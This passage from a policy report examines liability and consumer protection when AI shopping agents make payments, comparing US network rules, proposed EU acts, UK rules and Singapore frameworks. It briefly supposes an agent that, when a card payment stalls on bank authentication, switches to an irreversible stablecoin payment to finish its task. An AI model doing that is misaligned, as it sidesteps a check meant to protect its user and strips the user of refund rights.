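Visa and Mastercard already promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorized payments, and they have added rules and technical standards for agents. Neither appears to have matched American Express's promise to cover an agent's mistake when the cardholder authorized the agent to buy. All three have frameworks for agents' payments, but who bears the loss in a dispute is still largely undecided, according to *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* by Suresh, who leads agentic commerce at Worldpay,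 a payment processor whose merchants could end up paying. Mike Lozanoff, who heads merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive much the same about an agent that buys something nobody requested: "The rules here are not fully formed yet."

Both networks' zero-liability promises also exclude some commercial cards and some prepaid cards, and both networks expect cardholders to take care of their cards and report problems promptly. A bank could argue that a traveller who pasted a card number into an unvetted agent hadn't taken reasonable care. Federal law would still cap the loss from unauthorized use of a consumer's card, even if the network's promise didn't apply. If the agent had permission to pay but chose badly, the traveller would have to rely on the ordinary chargeback categories, which don't include mistakes by an agent.

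## Proposals in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore

American cardholders depend mostly on company promises when an agent makes a mistake, but the European Union may impose legal duties on the suppliers of shopping agents. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation on how businesses treat consumers. It would make it harder for a supplier to hide a commission, but would do much less for a traveller whose agent earns no commission and pays €390 in stablecoins because the card price is €400.

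The proposal is not law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force. Under a timetable cited in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

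### What the Digital Fairness Act would require of shopping agents

The act defines an "automated system" as software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as entering into a contract, without human intervention. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that, in the law firm Bristows' view, this could include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. Software still meets the definition even if the user approves every purchase, so it could cover Travala's booking agents, which need a final signature from the user's wallet.

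Article 26 would bind businesses that make such software available to consumers. These include both retailers with their own shopping assistants and suppliers of independent agents that buy from many merchants, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry. Freshfields' *Navigating the EU’s Digital Fairness Act* says the act would apply to all traders that target EU consumers, so suppliers based abroad would also be covered. But if a traveller builds their own agent from free software, there may be no supplier for the article to bind.

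The first time someone uses an agent, the supplier would have to make them choose one of three settings. The user could confirm every contract, confirm only contracts that meet criteria they set, or let the agent enter into contracts on its own. The user could change the setting at any time. Dolejš adds that the supplier would have to send the user a lasting record of the choice.

Suppose the traveller asks to approve any purchase above €300. The agent finds the €390 room and must present the key information about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity, before the traveller commits. The traveller sees a reasonable price and a familiar booking site, and agrees. EU law already makes shopping websites state which means of payment they accept, but it doesn't make them explain which payments a bank can reverse. None of the duties that Legal 500 describes would add that requirement,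 so the traveller would have agreed without learning that taking the discount meant giving up chargeback.

The criteria could help if they covered payment methods. "Ask me before any payment that my bank can't reverse" is a clear instruction, and software could follow it for a known list of methods. Legal 500's example of a criterion is a maximum price. If suppliers may decide which criteria to offer, many will probably offer only price and product category.

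#### Commissions and conflicts of interest

The strictest rule in Article 26 would apply when an agent's supplier receives any payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant. The supplier would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has given the agent full autonomy. Legal 500 describes the rule as a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification".

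The rule would apply when a booking site pays the developer 10% of each sale. The agent would have to stop and ask the user every time it proposed a room there. If an agent buys market data at four cents a query, the user's time spent answering would be worth more than the data, so the agent's supplier would have to give up commissions or charge a subscription instead.

A commission from a payment company is harder to fit into the rule. Suppose a stablecoin issuer pays the developer 50 cents whenever the agent pays with the issuer's token. The issuer isn't paying for a hotel contract, and the developer has no conflict of interest with the hotel. A court might read "any payment for proposing a contract" broadly enough to include the 50 cents, but the rule seems aimed at the choice of seller. The kickback ban discussed in the United States has the same weakness.

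The rule also does not protect the consumer when the agent has no hidden incentive and takes "lowest price" literally. Of the agency duties described earlier, Article 26 requires loyalty from the supplier but little of the care that a human travel agent would take over refund terms.

#### The exclusion of financial services

Article 26 doesn't apply to financial services. That may matter a good deal for the choice of payment rail, because an agent sometimes has to make a second contract to pay. It might take out a buy now, pay later loan for the room, or open an account with a crypto company and convert €390 into stablecoins. The traveller's confirmation setting would cover the hotel booking, but it might not cover the loan or the crypto account, which look like financial services. A traveller who had asked to confirm every contract could then have a right under this article to approve the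 room but not the loan that paid for it.

Other EU laws on consumer credit and crypto companies also require disclosures. Lenders and exchanges wrote those disclosures for people to read, but an agent could accept them in a fraction of a second.

#### Mistakes by the agent

The act would cover some mistakes. If the traveller had asked to confirm anything above €400 and the agent booked a €600 room without asking, the supplier would have broken Article 26. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, so the remedies for such practices would apply. Under current EU law these include compensation, so the traveller could claim the extra €200 from the supplier.

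The threat of a fine may deter suppliers more than such claims. For widespread infringements across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, though the traveller would get none of that money. A supplier with a turnover of €50 million would risk a fine of up to €3 million, as much as it would owe for 15,000 overruns of €200.

An agent could book a room in the wrong city without the supplier breaking the rules on confirmation, if the traveller had chosen full autonomy or the room cost less than the amount that needed confirmation. The traveller would then need another ground for a claim, such as a broken promise in the supplier's terms.

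The act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, state that a consumer who uses an agent doesn't waive any consumer rights. These include the right to cancel within 14 days for any reason, which is useful on every payment system and is described in the *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from BEUC, the federation of European consumer organizations. If an agent buys the wrong €60 jacket online with stablecoins, the buyer can generally send it back, and the shop must return the money even though the original transfer is final. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so it wouldn't help the traveller. It also relies on the seller to pay, and a fake jacket shop would keep the €60 even though it owed a refund.

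Article 27 would ease the duty to provide information when software acts on both sides of a sale. This is sensible up to a point, since a program does not need a large button or a readable font. But if sellers could send agents less information than they must show to people, an agent instructed to protect refunds might not receive the refund terms it needs to compare.

### What academics and consumer groups think of the proposal

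Four months before the Commission published its text, the law professor Christoph Busch set out the problems the text would have to solve. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a summary of his paper by the think tank CERRE, explains that EU consumer law assumes a human decides to buy. For example, a consumer must explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, which is why European shops label the final button with words such as "order with obligation to pay". Nobody has settled whether an agent can give that acknowledgement for its user.

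Busch also found that it is largely unclear under existing rules who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong product or authorizes a payment it shouldn't have. Busch warned that without clear rules on this, consumers would have little reason to trust agents, and wanted lawmakers to clarify whether contracts made through agents are valid.

After the proposal came out, Busch told journalists that it was the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years and that its rules for shopping agents were especially important. Busch has a stake in the text because, according to Dolejš, the Commission's impact assessment draws on Busch's work. Measured against the July paper, Article 26 deals with control much better than with losses. It sets out when an agent must ask the user, but it divides losses among the user, supplier and merchant only where the supplier has broken a rule.

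Busch suggests that companies should build information duties, consent and redress into the technical protocols that agents use, so that compliance becomes largely automatic. This would help with refunds, because Google's payment protocol currently has no field for users to require that a purchase be refundable. A legal duty to support such a field would stop merchants from rejecting it as unfamiliar.

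*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when they use AI agents. Before the Commission acted, the Portuguese consumer association DECO had warned more generally, in *A Digital Market That Works for Consumers* (2025), that rapid innovation, new digital agents and AI-based tools had brought new risks under the existing legal framework. Under Article 26, a consumer could still consent once, on the first day, to every contract the agent later makes.

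The most relevant criticism concerns another part of the act, which covers addictive apps. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves people to turn off addictive features themselves. The Commission had considered requiring companies to disable these features by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models. Yet 58% of the people who supported EU action in its consultation wanted the features off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where tiresome choices turned people against the law meant to protect them.

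The same objection applies to the settings for agents. Travellers would choose how much autonomy to give an agent on first use, when they know least about what it might do, and they would have to think of refunds themselves. Someone who didn't mention chargebacks in the instruction is unlikely to add them on a settings page. A default such as having the agent ask before the first irreversible payment above €20 would protect these people even if they didn't know what a chargeback is.

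### The EU Payment Services Regulation

The Payment Services Regulation (PSR) deals with the payment rather than the purchase. The Commission proposed it in June 2023 to replace much of the current directive, PSD2. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on November 27, 2025, but the new rules don't yet apply.

The agreement would extend refunds to some customers who were deceived into paying. If a fraudster poses as the customer's bank, the bank would have to refund the full amount, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. A bank would also be liable for losses if it failed to put proper fraud prevention in place. Online platforms that didn't remove fraudulent content after being told about it would have to compensate banks for refunds.

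Before a transfer, the sender's bank would also check whether the recipient's name matches the account number. This could protect an agent if an attacker has sent it altered bank details. If the invoice names the Hotel Bellevue but the account belongs to a private individual, the bank would report a mismatch, and a well-designed agent would stop. The check can't detect a fraudster who has opened an account under the name on the invoice, or a real hotel that is about to close.

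These refunds cover few of the ways in which an agent's purchase can fail. They don't cover a payment to a fake hotel, because the hotel doesn't impersonate a bank, or an agent's payment of €600 instead of €400, because no fraud is involved. The rules also don't address the choice between payment systems, so they would have no effect on an agent that chose an instant transfer over a credit card to save €5.

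### Authenticating a payer who isn't there

EU law affects agents more immediately through strong customer authentication. When someone pays online, their bank must normally confirm who they are with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the resulting code must also be tied to the exact amount and payee, so it stops working if anyone changes the amount from €390 to €900, for example.

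That last requirement is awkward for an agent that shops overnight. When the traveller asks for a room below €400 and goes to bed, neither the hotel nor the price is known yet, so there is nothing to which the code could be tied. The rules leave several ways around this:

- **Small payments.** A bank can skip authentication for online payments of up to €30. It must ask again after either five such payments or a total of €100, whichever of the two limits it has chosen to use. An agent that buys data at €0.05 a query would have to stop after five queries under one limit and after 2,000 under the other.
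- **Trusted payees.** The traveller can authenticate once to put a seller on a list at the bank, and the bank can then let payments to that seller through. This suits a favourite hotel chain but not a site that the agent discovered at midnight.
- **Low fraud rates.** A payment company can skip authentication for a card payment it considers low-risk, up to a limit that depends on its record. For a €400 room, its fraud rate on such card payments must be no higher than 0.01%, or one cent in every €100.
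- **Payments the merchant starts.** The traveller authenticates an agreement with a merchant, which can then charge the card later when the traveller is absent. Hotels use this for no-show fees.

The last of these comes closest to an agentic payment, but it requires an agreement with a particular merchant. A general permission to "pay any hotel up to €400" doesn't fit any of the four well.

The Commission's 2023 proposal for the PSR sought to extend the eight-week refund right for direct debits to merchant-initiated payments. This would give a traveller whose agent had overspent through such a payment stronger protection than anything in US payment law. The bank would return the €600, and the hotel would have to pursue the traveller if it thought the booking was binding.

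An agent with the traveller's password and access to the phone that receives the codes could complete every step while the traveller slept. But the bank would wrongly treat the traveller as having authenticated the payment, and sharing the password could weaken a later claim for a refund.

Strong authentication could push agents towards less protected payments. A card payment at three in the morning may fail because the traveller doesn't answer the bank's prompt. A self-custodied wallet involves no bank, so a payment needs only a signature from a key the agent already holds. An agent trying to complete its task therefore has a reason to switch to stablecoins even if they aren't cheaper. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but a designer could prevent it by instructing the agent not to treat a failed card payment as permission to pay another way.

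EU regulators have closed part of this gap. In June 2025 the European Banking Authority advised national authorities to treat transfers of single-currency stablecoins that crypto companies make for their customers as payment services, and to expect those companies to have the necessary authorization from March 2026. The advice extends strong authentication to wallets that a company holds for the customer, but it can't do so for self-custodied wallets.

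### The United Kingdom

British regulators have so far preferred to apply existing rules to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and payment companies, said in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra regulations for AI. In January 2026 it opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services over the long term, including through agents that act for consumers.

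The most useful existing rule is the FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023. It requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. If a bank's own shopping agent routinely moved customers from credit cards to instant transfers because these cost the bank less, the customers would lose their section 75 claims against the card issuer, and the bank could foresee that harm. The duty therefore gives the FCA a way to challenge an agent's choice of payment method, which neither EU text clearly provides. But it binds only firms that the FCA regulates, which may not include a technology company that supplies an agent and leaves the payment to another firm.

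In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for this wait-and-see approach, which it said exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. The committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who is accountable when AI causes harm. Such guidance could settle whether a bank must consider refund rights when it designs an agent.

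The Treasury, which is in charge of financial legislation, has dealt with the payment systems separately. In April 2025 it said it didn't intend to bring British stablecoins into payments regulation for the time being, although it would regulate the companies that issue them. A British traveller whose agent pays in stablecoins would therefore have some assurance about the token's value, as under the US and EU laws, but wouldn't be covered by the refund rules that apply to bank payments.

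The Treasury and the FCA have also promoted variable recurring payments, a form of bank transfer that suits agents better than most. The customer authenticates once and sets a maximum for each payment, a total for each period and an end date. A licensed company can then send payments to the agreed payee without asking the customer again. If the limits were £400 per payment and £800 per month, the bank would stop an agent from sending more than £800 in a month, even if the agent was faulty or someone had manipulated it.

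The industry designed the first commercial scheme for regular bills and for payments to public bodies and financial firms, where the payee is known and non-delivery is rare. Extending it to general shopping would recreate the problem of the €390 room. These payments normally go through Faster Payments, so they are final, and they cost merchants less than card payments. If a shop offered £5 off for using them, a cost-minimizing agent would accept, and the buyer would lose the card's purchase protection. Regulators could prevent this by requiring purchase protection before the scheme expands to shops, though paying for it would reduce the saving.

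### Singapore

In August 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, set out work on checking an agent's identity, permissions and limits before money moves. An identity check would block a stranger's agent that had obtained the traveller's card details. A permissions check would stop an agent allowed only to book hotels from buying concert tickets, and a $400 spending limit would stop it from booking the $600 room.

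An agent with its own identity would also not need the customer's password, because the bank could recognize the agent directly. Under Singapore's guidelines on electronic payments, bank customers should not disclose their access codes to anyone, and a customer who does may have to bear the loss from an unauthorized payment. A traveller who types a banking password into an agent takes that risk. If the agent has its own identity, the traveller can also withdraw its permission without changing the password.

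The $390 stablecoin payment could pass all three checks, since the right agent would be buying a permitted item within its limit. It would fail only if the permissions also restricted the means of payment. The signed mandates described earlier have the same limitation. Someone must also perform the checks, and a self-custodied wallet has no bank to do so.

Another Singaporean document comes closer to addressing finality. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and promotes the digital economy, published a voluntary framework for organizations that deploy AI agents. It recommends human approval at important points, including before irreversible actions, and gives payments as an example. Read literally, this would call for approval even of a four-cent stablecoin payment. If organizations applied it only to larger sums, it would suit the hotel booking,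 because they could justify asking for approval of the stablecoin payment, which is irreversible, but not of the card payment, which can be reversed.

Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in effect since December 2024, a bank must cover a customer's loss from certain phishing scams if it failed in specified duties, such as sending alerts. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company didn't, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework excludes scams in which the victim authorized the payment, so it probably wouldn't cover a loss to a fake hotel that deceived an agent.

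This way of dividing losses could work for agents. The supplier would pay if its agent exceeded a limit, the bank if it failed to check the agent's permissions, and the merchant if it ignored a signed condition. The traveller would still lose the $390 if the hotel had closed and everyone had followed the rules.

### The global banks' principles

The group of global banks that published principles on agentic commerce in September 2026 has warned about gaps in consumer protection, and its members could help close them. Banks can offer more protection than the law requires, so each could promise to refund purchases in which an agent exceeded a signed limit, as American Express has said it will.

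Principles from banks have less influence over which payment system an agent chooses. A bank can make card payments safer for agents, but it can't stop a merchant from offering a discount to customers who pay without a bank.

### How the proposals compare

The table compares these measures with the main US proposals. "Rail choice" refers to cases where the agent follows its instructions and picks a cheaper payment method with weaker refund rights.

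| Proposal or measure | Agent error | Rail choice | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Covered if the supplier ignores the user's confirmation settings | Only if the user's criteria can include payment methods | The supplier, if it breaks the rules |
| EU: Payment Services Regulation (provisionally agreed) | Only if the payment counts as unauthorized | Not covered | Banks, for unauthorized payments and for fraudsters who pose as the bank |
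| UK: Consumer Duty (in force) | May cover faults in a regulated firm's own agent | May cover a firm that steers customers to worse protection | The regulated firm |
| UK: variable recurring payments (in use) | Limits the loss | Not covered | The user, for payments within the limits |
| Singapore: checks on identity, permissions and limits | Could stop overspending | Only if permissions restrict the payment method | The checks alone don't fund a refund |
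| Singapore: framework for AI agents (voluntary) | Human approval could catch some errors | Helps if an irreversible payment triggers a question | The framework doesn't fund a refund |
| US: stablecoin accounts under Regulation E (withdrawn) | Mostly not covered | Not covered, though it would have made one rail safer | The wallet company, for theft |
| US: ban on kickbacks (suggested) | Not covered | Only if someone paid the developer | The ban doesn't fund a refund |
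| US: private network rules (suggested) | Could be covered | Could require a warning before the agent leaves the network | The company that broke the network's rules |
| US: paper by Meta and the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards | Covered if the agent exceeds its mandate | Not covered | The user within the mandate; companies beyond it |
| US: Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act (not passed) | Only if deceiving an agent counts as deceiving its user | Not covered | The sender's and recipient's institutions |
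| US: American Express's cover (announced) | Covered if the purchase departs from an authenticated instruction | Not covered | American Express |
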